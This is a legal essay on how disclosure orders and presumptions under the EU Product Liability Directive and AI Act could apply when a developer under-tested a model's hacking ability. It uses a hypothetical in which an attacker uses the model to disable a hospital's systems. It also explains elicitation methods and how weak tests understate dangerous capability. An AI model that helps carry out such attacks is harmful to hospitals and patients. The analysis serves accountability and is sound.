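# Burden-shifting presumptions and disclosure orders in disputes over how AI models were tested

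## Elicitation disputes and the burden of proof

Burden-shifting presumptions and disclosure orders are legal tools that help a party prove facts its opponent is better placed to know. A disclosure order makes the opponent hand over documents or data. A presumption lets a court treat a fact as proved once the party has shown another fact that is easier to prove. Both are old tools, and courts have used them when a manufacturer or employer holds most of the evidence about what went wrong. They matter for AI because people harmed by an AI product and regulators investigating one usually cannot see how the company built and tested it.

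An elicitation dispute is a legal dispute over whether a developer missed a model's dangerous capability because it tested the model too weakly. For example, a developer might test whether a model can break into computer networks before releasing it. The model scores low and the developer releases it, but someone later finds that it could break into networks all along.

### Why a low score may reflect the test

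A dangerous-capability test is a set of tasks that stand in for a harm. For hacking, testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a secret string in a target system. The score is the share of tasks the model solves. If the score is low, the developer argues that the model would be of little use to an attacker.

The strength of that inference depends on the means the model had. Elicitation is getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can write prompts that break a problem into steps, give the model tools such as a command line, or collect several answers and keep the best. They can also put the model inside a scaffold, a program that runs it in a loop and feeds results back to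 it. Two further techniques change the model itself. Testers can fine-tune it, which means giving it extra training on the kind of task in question, or they can test a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do. Under-elicitation is testing so weakly that the result understates what the model can do.

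Extra attempts can raise one model's score substantially and leave another's unchanged. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of forty tasks on any one try, and that the tries are independent. With one attempt per task, it solves about four. With *k* attempts, its chance of at least one success on a task is 1 − 0.9^*k*. For nine attempts, that is about 61%, or about 24 of the forty tasks. A second model that always solves the same four tasks and can never solve the others still scores four after nine attempts, or nine hundred. A single-attempt result of 4 out of 40 fits both models, and only repeated runs can tell them apart.

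Computing time works in a similar way. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model may read and write during a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that would take a human longer also take a model more tokens. If the score is still rising when the tester stops the run, it establishes only a lower bound on the model's ability.

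### How far scores have moved

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this across seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Their main experiment tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of those benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without it. The researchers set token caps higher than the usual published ones, replaced the older parts of long runs with summaries so that the model could continue, and let it submit answers repeatedly.

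On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many disciplines, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. The margins on these averages (±11.0 and ±10.4) are nearly as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. On the other three benchmarks, two in software engineering and one in medicine, the extra budget added 0.3 to 1.3 points. A court therefore could not assume that a larger token budget would have changed a given score.

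Hacking does seem to be an area where a larger token budget would improve results. McFadyen and colleagues drew on earlier AISI runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at a cap of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per run at that cap. Ten attempts at each of forty tasks would therefore cost about $4,000, which a frontier developer would struggle to call prohibitive, though the total grows with every model version and every extra set of tasks.

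An outsider can do a good deal with fewer resources. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) took an older open model that solved 58% of a set of school-level hacking tasks on a single attempt. They improved on that baseline by more than 40%, with under $36 of computing, by varying the number of attempts, the length of each run, the prompts, the scaffold and the training. They recommend that testers, at a minimum, keep raising the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This is one of the few proposed standards for an adequate test that a judge could apply without much technical help.

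The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes two cases in which a developer's initial testing produced a much lower score than later analysis or testing did. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. The post adds that Meta's model did not in fact have dangerous hacking capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its reasoning was bad. In a lawsuit, then, proving that a test was too weak does not prove that the model was dangerous, or vice versa.

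### The worked case

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model in the EU and the United States in March 2027. Before release, it ran the model on 40 public hacking tasks, with one attempt per task and no tools, and the model solved 4. Its published safety report gives the score but omits the settings. Six months after the release, a university team runs the same 40 tasks with common tools and more attempts, and the model solves 24. An attacker then uses the model to disable a hospital's computer systems. The delay in treatment injures a patient, families lose private data, and the hospital loses revenue.

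| | What an outsider knows | What only the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| The original test | The score, 4 of 40 | The settings, and why staff chose them |
| Other tests | The university's 24 of 40 | Any unpublished runs and their scores |
| Records of runs | The university's own logs | Logs showing whether the model refused, gave up, lacked a tool or came close |
| The model | The public version, with its safeguards | The exact version it tested, and any version without refusals |
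| Warnings | Whatever critics published | Internal messages from testers who doubted the score |
| The attack | The damage, and traces left on the hospital's systems | The attacker's exchanges with the model, if the developer kept them |

Developers do leave out the settings in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight companies disclosed about elicitation for models current in late 2025. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave some detail and the other five did not mention the subject. Independent testers rarely supply the missing information. Charnock and colleagues report that these testers typically get days rather than weeks with a model, and often cannot see its internal workings.

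In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) write that AI companies tend to have models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure that their opponents lack. They call the result a "Catch-22" because claimants need the evidence to justify their request for it. They examined 24 proceedings over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. They also argue that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. The university team, for example, never saw the developer's logs, but with ordinary access and enough computing power it produced a number that needs explaining.

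The developer can dispute that number. Wei and colleagues distinguish tasks that an attacker can restart at will from tasks where failure leaves traces, as when a login page locks the account after several wrong guesses. A live hospital network is closer to the second kind, so a score that depends on many fresh attempts may overstate the danger there. The developer can also say that the university had six more months of public know-how to draw on. No developer can try everything, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats any developer's capability result as a lower bound because others will always find ways to get more out of a model. But the paper still expects developers to publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions, and the developer in the worked case did neither.

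### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Whoever brings a claim normally has to prove it. But "burden of proof" has meant two different duties, which the US Supreme Court distinguished in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court of a fact, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a fact, or lose the point without a full hearing.

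The case involved a Labor Department practice called the "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming benefits won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. An administrative judge relied on it to find that Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had black lung disease and was totally disabled. A review board considered the two sides' evidence equally strong and upheld the award. The Supreme Court rejected the rule because federal statute puts the burden of persuasion on the party seeking the award. With the medical evidence evenly balanced, the choice of rule determined whether Ondecko would win.

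The standard of proof, which is a separate matter, is how sure the court must be. In American civil cases the default is the "preponderance of the evidence", as the Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). English courts call their equivalent the balance of probabilities, and both require the fact to be more likely than not. Once the court has decided, it treats the fact as either having happened or not. "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened," Lord Hoffmann said in the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* in 2008. If the judge remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses on that fact. Some civil-law countries ask for more. A German judge must be convinced that the assertion is true, with enough certainty to silence reasonable doubt in practice, so a 51% probability is not enough. A patient with the same experts and logs might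 therefore prove the developer's failure in London but not in Berlin, so any rule that eases proof helps patients more in Germany.

A rebuttable presumption requires a court to treat a fact as proved once certain other facts are shown, unless the opponent disproves it. Ondecko also benefited from one. He had to show that his disease came from his work, and a regulation presumed this for any miner with black lung disease who had spent at least ten years in the mines. The presumption let him prove his years of employment, which is easy to do, instead of the origin of his disease, which is hard. Presumptions vary in strength. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the ordinary presumption in a federal civil case requires the opponent only to produce some evidence against the presumed fact, and the burden of persuasion does not shift. A stronger kind requires the opponent to prove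 the contrary.

Rules that make proof easier therefore change at least one of three things: who gets the evidence, who must speak first, and who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. In the worked case, for example, the injured patient says the developer's test was inadequate.

A disclosure order gives the claimant the test settings and logs, but she still bears the burden of proof, so she loses if the logs are ambiguous.

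If a rule shifts the burden of production, the developer must produce evidence of how it tested and why, or lose the point. This helps the patient a lot against a developer that would rather stay silent, but much less against one that sends a credible engineer to testify that single-attempt tests were common at the time. That testimony meets the developer's burden, and the patient must still prove the point.

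Shifting the burden of persuasion matters at the end of the trial, if the judge has heard both experts and cannot choose between them. The patient then wins, whereas the developer would win under the ordinary rule. The shift does not give the patient any documents.

The evidence is probably evenly balanced more often in elicitation disputes than in most litigation. Models of very different ability can score 4 out of 40, the developer may have deleted its logs or retired the version it tested, and experts disagree about how much elicitation is enough. If good records survive, disclosure will mostly resolve the dispute and the burden of persuasion will seldom affect the outcome, but a disclosure order can achieve little if the records are gone.

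### Compensation claims and enforcement cases

The same weak test can lead to two kinds of proceeding, which require proof of different things. In a compensation claim, the patient, the families and the hospital must each prove a loss that the law recognises and connect it to a defect in the product or to the developer's fault. The patient could prove that the developer under-elicited its model and still lose, because the attacker might have succeeded with a different model, or because a better test might not have led the developer to change anything.

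In an enforcement case, a regulator can act on the breach of a duty to test even if nobody was hurt. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, for instance, commits its signatories to elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation. A regulator that learned of the single attempt and the missing tools could open a case in April 2027, months before the attack. The university's result would help the regulator show that the test was poor, but the regulator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

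Conversely, a developer might test thoroughly by every standard of the day and still miss the capability. A regulator enforcing a testing duty would then have no breach to punish, but the patient might still have a claim, because liability for a defective product does not depend on whether the manufacturer was careless.

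## Court-ordered disclosure under the EU Product Liability Directive

The EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay compensation for harm their defective products cause, even if they took every care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The current version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a directive from 1985 and makes two changes that matter to the patient in the worked case. Software now counts as a product, and courts in every member state must be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. *Product Liability Directive* (2024), an article in the Journal of European Tort Law, describes the aim as adapting the old rules to the digital age and making it easier for consumers to enforce their rights in court.

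The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill to bring the Directive into German law, treats software as a product wherever it runs, including in the cloud. A model that users reach through a website is therefore a product. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity.

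### Who can claim in the worked case

Only natural persons, not companies or public bodies, have a right to compensation. The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The patient qualifies because the delay in treatment injured her. If national law passes her claim to a health insurer that paid for her care, the insurer can sue in her place.

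The families can claim for the loss of photographs that relatives had stored on the hospital's system if the attacker wiped them. If the attacker only copied the files, no data was destroyed or corrupted, and the families would have to rely on data protection law. Medical records are a harder case because the hospital keeps them for its own professional use, even though they concern private people. In written evidence to the German parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the Berlin law professor Wagner (2026) expects that lost private data will rarely support a substantial claim in Germany.

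The hospital cannot claim under the Directive. It can still sue for negligence under national law, which the Directive leaves in place, but it may then have no right to disclosure. Wagner points out that the German bill grants that right for claims under the new product liability law, but apparently not for negligence claims over the same product. The patient could therefore obtain test logs that the hospital has no equivalent right to request, even though the hospital's loss is much larger.

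The developer might also argue that the model merely gave the attacker information. In *Krone* (2021), a case about a newspaper's wrong health tip, the EU Court of Justice held that inaccurate information falls outside product liability. The EU legislature kept that rule in recital 13 of the new Directive, one of the numbered explanations that come before the articles and that courts use to interpret the Directive. Wagner concludes that someone who follows a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice has no claim under product liability law, even if it damages their health. How far this applies to hacking probably depends on what the model did. If it explained a technique and the attacker carried it out, the developer has a respectable argument. The argument is much weaker if the attacker connected the model to tools and the model ran the commands itself.

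### Dates and national laws

The Directive applies to products that a company first supplies or puts into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The EU corrected the error in May 2026.

The model in the worked case came out in March 2027, so the new rules cover it. A model released before the cut-off stays under the old ones, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product within the new rules. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates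 a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the level of risk. Developers update their models often, so a claimant might need the original risk assessment just to establish which law applies.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. As of early December, at least four of the 27 have done so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so by August. The German parliament passed its law in October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German rules apply from 9 December. Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn, so the total may be higher. In August, Reed Smith found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

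If the patient lives in a country that is late in putting the Directive into national law, she cannot rely on the Directive itself against the developer, because the EU Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private party. Judges must still read existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. This might produce some disclosure, but it would be an uncertain basis for a presumption against the developer.

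Member states may not give claimants more or less protection than the Directive does, unless it allows them to. But disclosure follows national court procedure, so practice will vary. Reed Smith reports that some countries are writing new provisions while others rely wholly or partly on existing ones. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new disclosure duty goes further than the country's current rules on producing documents.

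### What the patient must show first

The patient has to sue before she can use Article 9, the Directive's disclosure rule. Countries may keep procedures for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit, but the Directive does not require such procedures. Wagner thinks this matters little in practice. A developer that knows a court can order disclosure later has a reason to share its records early if doing so would persuade the patient to drop a hopeless claim.

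The claimant must then present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The Directive does not define plausibility, but the standard must be lower than proof, because a claimant who could already prove her case would have little need for disclosure.

Claimants in EU competition cases face a similar test, but some start from a much stronger position than the patient, who has no official finding to point to. Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases* describes *Meliá*, which the EU Court decided in January 2026. A Portuguese consumer association wanted documents from a hotel chain, and it could cite a European Commission decision that the chain had discriminated between customers by nationality or residence.

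The claimant's best evidence is the university's score of 24 out of 40, which makes it plausible that the model could hack far better than the developer reported. But her claim for compensation also depends on the attack, so she needs evidence linking the model to it, such as a police report or traces on the hospital's systems. The developer's record of the attacker's exchanges with the model might settle whether it was used, but she cannot demand that record until her claim is plausible. The "Catch-22" that Cen and colleagues describe therefore remains, though a plausibility test makes it easier to escape than a full standard of proof would.

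### What the developer must hand over

Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The developer could object that its testing is irrelevant, because liability does not depend on fault and the court judges the model rather than the people who tested it. That objection fails for the test transcripts, which are direct evidence of what the model could do. It is stronger for internal messages about whether the test was good enough. Those messages become relevant mainly if the developer argues that nobody could have discovered the defect, or if they show that staff foresaw how attackers would use the model.

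Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, which affects whom the patient should sue. If the developer is based outside the EU, she can also claim against its EU importer or authorised representative. That may help her get paid, but a representative may never have seen the test logs, so she should include the developer in the claim. Wagner notes that the German bill gives claimants no right to evidence from third parties, including the product safety authorities. The patient could ask the developer for a report it received from an outside tester, but she could not use Article 9 to get the tester's own notes.

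Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including third parties. The factors that courts weigh in competition cases are a sensible guide. Greenberg Traurig's *Evidence Disclosure in Follow-On Claims May Require Parties to Create New Documents* (2022) sets them out, and they include how well the available facts support the claim, the scope and cost of disclosure, and whether the evidence contains confidential information about other people. Copying forty stored transcripts costs almost nothing, but searching every employee's messages is expensive, and handing over unrelated users' conversations would invade their privacy.

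The court can take measures to keep trade secrets confidential during and after the case, either on a party's reasoned request or on its own initiative. Under the German bill, a judge can classify information as confidential and restrict who sees it. A developer that calls its testing methods a trade secret can therefore expect the court to limit who sees them, but that claim alone does not excuse it from disclosing them.

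The court can also require the developer to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This is important for AI tests because the records of long agent runs can amount to millions of words, much of it computer output. The patient would learn very little from the raw files, even if the developer disclosed all of them.

A defendant can also ask for relevant evidence at the claimant's disposal if it shows that it needs the evidence to counter the claim. The developer would likely ask for the patient's medical records, because it may argue that she would have suffered the same injury without the delay. If the university gave her its logs, the developer can also ask for those and check how many attempts lay behind the 24. Neither side can use Article 9 to obtain the hospital's security logs, because the hospital is not a party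 to her claim. They would need to use another national procedure.

### If the developer refuses

Under Article 10(2)(a), the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that Article 9(1) required. In the German bill, this presumption applies only if the developer disobeys a court order, so ignoring a letter from the patient's lawyer does not trigger it. Article 10's other presumptions of defectiveness do not depend on a failure to disclose.

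The developer can rebut the presumption, but it must either produce the documents it is withholding or do without them. This helps the patient considerably, because she no longer has to prove, without access to those documents, that the model was unsafe.

However, this presumption covers only the defect. The patient must still prove her injury and, unless another rule helps her, that the defect caused it. This can give the developer a reason to withhold the evidence she needs most. Suppose the attacker's exchanges show the model writing the code that shut down the hospital. If the developer withholds them, the court presumes a defect, which the university's result may already have largely proved, but the patient still lacks her best evidence of causation. A judge might draw a conclusion from the refusal under national rules of evidence, or threaten a fine, but the Directive requires neither.

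It is also unclear how much evidence must be missing for the presumption to apply. Read literally, it applies even if a developer hands over forty transcripts and withholds one relevant message. A court might read it less strictly and ask whether the missing item could have affected its decision. Until the EU Court settles the point, the patient is safest asking for an order so specific that nobody can dispute whether the developer obeyed it.

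### What an order could list

An order in the worked case would start with the published score. For each of the 40 runs, the developer would disclose the full transcript, the exact model version, the prompt and the result. It would state which tools and scaffold the testers supplied, or confirm that they supplied none. It would also give the number of attempts and the limits on tokens, time and computing cost, and mark every run that stopped because it hit a limit. An expert could then tell whether the model failed at the task or the test ended too soon.

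The order would also cover the refusal logs, which record each run in which the model declined to continue. An attacker may find a way around a refusal, so the developer would also have to say whether it tested a version without refusals and disclose any results.

The order should also cover other hacking tests of the same model, including any the developer never published. Otherwise, a developer that ran five tests and reported the lowest score could comply by disclosing only that one. The order should cover the period from the first tests until the attack, not just until the release in March 2027. If a manufacturer can still update its product, the court judges defectiveness as of the moment the product leaves the manufacturer's control, so what the developer learned from the university's result is relevant.

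Disclosure of internal debate about the strength of the test needs the tightest limits. A court could restrict the request to the testing team and the managers who approved the release, and to messages about the number of attempts, the missing tools or the reliability of the score. Reed Smith warns that many member states do not treat communications with a company's in-house lawyers as privileged, so even an email asking the legal department whether one attempt was enough might have to be disclosed.

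The order would finish with the attacker's exchanges with the model, confined to the accounts that investigators have linked to the attack.

### Compiling new documents and running new tests

The developer may have all this information, but not in one place. The settings might be in configuration files, the token counts in a billing system and the results in a spreadsheet. The patient would want a table with a row for each run, but the developer could reply that no such document exists.

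The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) rejected a similar argument in *PACCAR* (C-163/21). Truck buyers in Spain had sued manufacturers over a price cartel and wanted lists of truck models and prices, sorted to suit their calculations. The manufacturers objected that creating new documents would burden them excessively. The Court held that under the competition rules a party may have to create documents by compiling or classifying information, knowledge or data it already has. A national court still has to balance the interests in each case, as *Disclosure of Evidence in Private Enforcement of Competition Law* (Imgarten, 2022) explains.

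*PACCAR* interprets a different directive, but the EU legislature adopted the same idea for defective products in recital 42, which describes evidence as including documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying what is available. The law firm Covington reported on its blog Inside Privacy in June 2026 that Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order newly created documents. Finland's draft limits orders to how a party presents existing evidence, and rules out fines or bailiffs to enforce them. The Danish draft fits the recital better, but a recital cannot override an article. A Finnish court could also try to reach much the same result through the duty to present evidence understandably.

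Courts almost everywhere should therefore be able to order a table of settings, and a developer with well-organised logs could produce it with a short script. Sorting the 36 failures into refusals, missing tools and near misses is more contentious, because somebody has to judge each transcript. But this still only classifies existing data, and the patient's expert can check the labels against the transcripts.

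Recalculating a score is also close to what *PACCAR* allows. If the developer had stored five attempts per task but published only the result of the first, it could use its own records to count the tasks the model solved at least once. Google DeepMind did something similar when it recalculated its score for AI research skill.

Article 9 does not reach the results of a new test, because it covers evidence at the defendant's disposal and those results do not yet exist. If the developer ran each task once, compiling its records will not show what the model would have done on the tenth attempt. An order to run the tasks again would cost little to carry out, but it would require the developer to generate facts it does not have, and neither *PACCAR* nor the recital extends disclosure to that. A developer that declines to run the test has therefore not failed to disclose, and Article 10(2)(a) does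 not apply.

A better option for the patient is to ask for access to the version of the model that the developer tested, arguing that the model is itself relevant evidence, and have her own expert run the tasks. The court could also appoint an expert. German judges, for example, have a general power to order inspections and expert reports. Either way, the developer would have to provide secure access and probably some technical help, but someone else would design and run the test.

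### Transcripts that contain hazardous information

Some of this evidence could help future attackers. A transcript might contain a working method for breaking into software that hospitals still use. In a dispute about biological weapons, it might contain laboratory instructions. The Directive has no provision on hazardous information, so a court would have to adapt the rules on confidentiality.

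Article 9(4) is the best starting point because it requires courts to consider the legitimate interests of third parties and mentions confidential information and trade secrets only as examples. People whose systems an attacker could break into surely have such an interest. Article 9(5), which expressly empowers courts to impose secrecy measures, is narrower because it covers only trade secrets and alleged trade secrets. An unpublished hacking method may well qualify as a trade secret, since it can have commercial value as long as it stays secret. But trade secret law still fits this problem poorly, because it protects the owner of the information and the danger here is to other people.

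Restricting access may not be enough either. Wagner criticises the German procedure for lacking a true in-camera stage, in which the judge and neutral experts see the evidence but the opposing party, and possibly its lawyers, do not. EU trade secret law requires that at least one person from each side and their lawyers have access, but Wagner argues that this binds courts only in lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets. On this reading, the German legislature could create an in-camera procedure for product liability cases, which he considers urgent.

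He makes this argument about business secrets, and it is at least as strong for hazardous ones. An in-camera procedure limits the patient's right to be heard, since she cannot challenge a document she has never seen. But a court with no safe way to examine a transcript may refuse to order its disclosure, which would be worse for her.

Much of the evidence in an elicitation dispute is safe to disclose. The patient can have the number of attempts, the tools, the token limits and the outcomes in full. The 40 tasks in the worked case are public, so transcripts of the model attempting them should reveal little that is new. The hazard lies in unpublished tests against software in current use and in the attacker's own exchanges. For these, the court could give the lawyers redacted copies and let a neutral expert read the originals on the developer's premises. The expert could report how close the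 model came to succeeding without describing how. The same expert should check the redactions, because a developer would be tempted to label embarrassing passages as dangerous.

Judges need to take similar care when writing their judgments. Member states must publish final judgments of their appeal courts and highest courts in these cases, so explaining the model's abilities too precisely would make the method public.

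### Will claimants use disclosure to fish?

The main objection to Article 9 is that people will sue on weak evidence to search a company's files for something better. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argues that the disclosure rules conflict with fundamental principles of German civil procedure, and that companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against such searches.

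Wagner replies that such warnings, including comparisons with American discovery, come too late because the EU has already made the decision and Germany has to carry it out. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to rewrite the German bill, but it doesn't address whether claimants will make speculative requests. German law already gives disclosure rights to owners of patents, trademarks and copyrights, to cartel victims and to investors. Wagner argues, more persuasively, that it would be absurd to give people with severe physical injuries weaker rights.

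The conditions in Article 9 also make speculative requests fairly unattractive. The patient has to file a lawsuit and present evidence before she receives anything, and in Germany the losing party generally pays the winner's legal costs up to a statutory amount. The German government expects few orders and estimates that disclosure will cost all companies together about €26,000 a year. Even if orders are that rare, a single elicitation dispute could easily cost more than this, since lawyers might have to review months of staff messages.

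The objection is weak against a request for the settings behind a score that the developer chose to publish, because the patient knows which test she is asking about and why it matters. It is much stronger against a request for everything the company ever wrote about hacking, which a court should refuse as disproportionate.

DIHK's complaint about documentation seems weaker for AI testing, because good records of the tools, attempts and limits would often clear a developer that had tested properly, and they take little effort to keep. The harder problem is that disclosure could discourage candour within the company. A tester who knows that a court may read her messages might raise her doubts about a score by phone, or keep them to herself, and the developer would then be less likely to fix the test before release.

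## When EU courts presume that a product is defective

If the developer obeys the disclosure order, the patient gets the developer's records but still has to prove that the model was defective. Article 10 of the Directive starts from that rule and then relaxes it. A court must presume a defect if the developer withholds evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule, if it obviously malfunctions, or if a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The 1985 directive already gave claimants two advantages over people suing for negligence: they did not have to prove fault, and manufacturers had few defences. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (Rimkutė, 2025) treats the new presumptions as a third advantage.

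### Why a weak test is only evidence

Under Article 7, a court decides how much safety a person is entitled to expect by considering the expectations of the public at large and all the circumstances. Article 7(2) gives examples of these circumstances, including the product's design and presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, product safety requirements and official recalls, but it does not list the quality of the manufacturer's testing.

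Suppose two developers release identical models with the same safeguards and the same descriptions. One ran each hacking task once, without giving the model tools. The other tested for months, learned what its model could do and released it anyway. Both models pose the same danger to the public, so either both are defective or neither is. The patient therefore does not have to prove that the developer tested badly, and that proof alone would not win her case.

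It is less obvious what she does have to prove. The ability to solve 24 of 40 hacking tasks can hardly be a defect by itself, since a hospital's own security staff might buy a model with that ability so they can find weaknesses before criminals do. Her better argument is that the model combined this ability with safeguards too weak to stop a stranger from using it against a hospital.

The weak test helps her make that argument. It undermines the developer's best evidence, the score of 4 out of 40. It may also explain the weak safeguards, if staff chose them for a model they believed to be harmless. The developer published the score in a safety report, so the score is part of how it presented the product and gives the public a reason to expect a model that is poor at hacking.

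Wagner (2024) argues that the manufacturer's care matters more than the phrase "liability without fault" suggests. If one bottle in a batch has a crack, a court only has to compare it with the maker's specifications. A hazard in the design affects every unit, so the court needs a standard for how safe the design should have been. Wagner thinks it cannot set one without weighing the cost of further precautions against the risk they would remove. Germany's Federal Court of Justice does this for design defects, whereas France's Cour de cassation has refused to weigh risks and benefits for medicines. The weak test would probably count for more in Germany, because more attempts at each task would have cost little and a developer that knew the result could have blocked the most dangerous requests.

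The developer will reply that nobody is entitled to expect a tool to be safe in a criminal's hands. A kitchen knife does not become defective when someone commits a stabbing with it. The developer can cite recital 46, in which the EU legislature explained that reasonably foreseeable use covers only intended uses, ordinary uses and those that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

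But that passage explains the presumption for obvious malfunctions, and foreseeable use is only one of the circumstances in Article 7. Under Recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, even though such a vulnerability usually does harm only when somebody breaks the law. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker here used the product against something else rather than attacking the product itself. The EU Court has not ruled on this point, which could decide the case before any presumption applies.

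### When one copy can stand for all

The patient cannot examine the model as it was during the attack. In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13 and C-504/13), decided in 2015, the EU Court eased a similar problem. The manufacturer had found through its own quality checks that a component in some of its pacemakers and implantable defibrillators might fail. *Defective Products* (West 2015), a barrister's note on the case, explains that the pacemakers' batteries might run down early, so that the devices stopped pacing the heart. Michelmores, a law firm, puts the risk of failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level. Health insurers sued over the cost of replacing the devices. They could not show that any particular pacemaker had been faulty because, as Courthouse News reports, nobody had tested the old ones before they were destroyed.

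The Court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective. Sanchez-Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, quotes the Court's reason, the devices' "abnormal potential for damage". A probability of failure was therefore enough, and the insurers did not have to show that any one pacemaker would have failed. By the same reasoning, the patient should not have to show that the model succeeds at every attack, and a score of 24 out of 40 is at least the right kind of evidence.

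The ruling suits software well, since every copy of a model version contains the same trained numbers and should behave in much the same way. The university's findings about the public version should also hold for the attacker's sessions, unless the developer changed the safeguards in between or gave some customers a less restricted version.

The developer could argue, however, that this rule does not extend to general-purpose software. The Court relied on the vulnerability of people who depend on a pacemaker, and Recital 30 of the new Directive, which keeps the rule, again mentions life-sustaining devices. The recital also requires that another product in the series be "already proven to be defective", so somebody has to prove the first defect. If the patient succeeds, the families suing over lost photographs could cite her case, but she may have no earlier successful claim to cite.

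### Breach of a mandatory safety rule

Under Article 10(2)(b), the court must presume that the model was defective if the patient shows that it does not comply with a mandatory product safety requirement in EU or national law, and that the requirement is meant to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the patient must still link the defect to her injury.

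Even a minor breach can trigger the presumption, because the final text sets no threshold for seriousness. Jones Day (2023) objected to the draft because an infringement with practically no effect on safety would be enough. But the breached rule must be meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Wagner gives the example of a diesel car that breaks clean-air rules and then has an accident. The emissions did not make the accident more likely, so the breach should not make the manufacturer liable for it.

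In an elicitation dispute, the obvious law to cite is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Even if this duty covers the developer's model and allowing one attempt per task without tools breached it, the patient can use the presumption only if a duty to test counts as a product safety requirement and protects people like her.

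She has a respectable case on both points. The duty is binding, and Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act lists a high level of protection for health and safety among the Act's aims. Recital 110 includes offensive hacking and interference with critical infrastructure among the risks of these models, which nearly describes the attack on the hospital.

Some practitioners also treat the AI Act as product safety law. An article from the legal directory Chambers counts the Act's requirements among those that can trigger the presumption. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the duties for general-purpose models as safety obligations. Recital 46 of the Directive also supports the patient, because it applies the presumption to a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. A missing log does not injure anyone, so a rule that helps people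 discover a danger can evidently be a safety requirement.

The developer's best argument is that Article 10(2)(b) applies if "the product does not comply", whereas a testing duty binds the company. Otherwise, if only one of the two developers with identical models breached its duty, the presumption would apply to only one of two identical products. The logging example also fits this reading, since a product either has a logging function or lacks one. Wagner describes the AI Act's requirements as general and mostly procedural. His examples are transparency and human oversight, but a duty to evaluate is procedural in the same sense.

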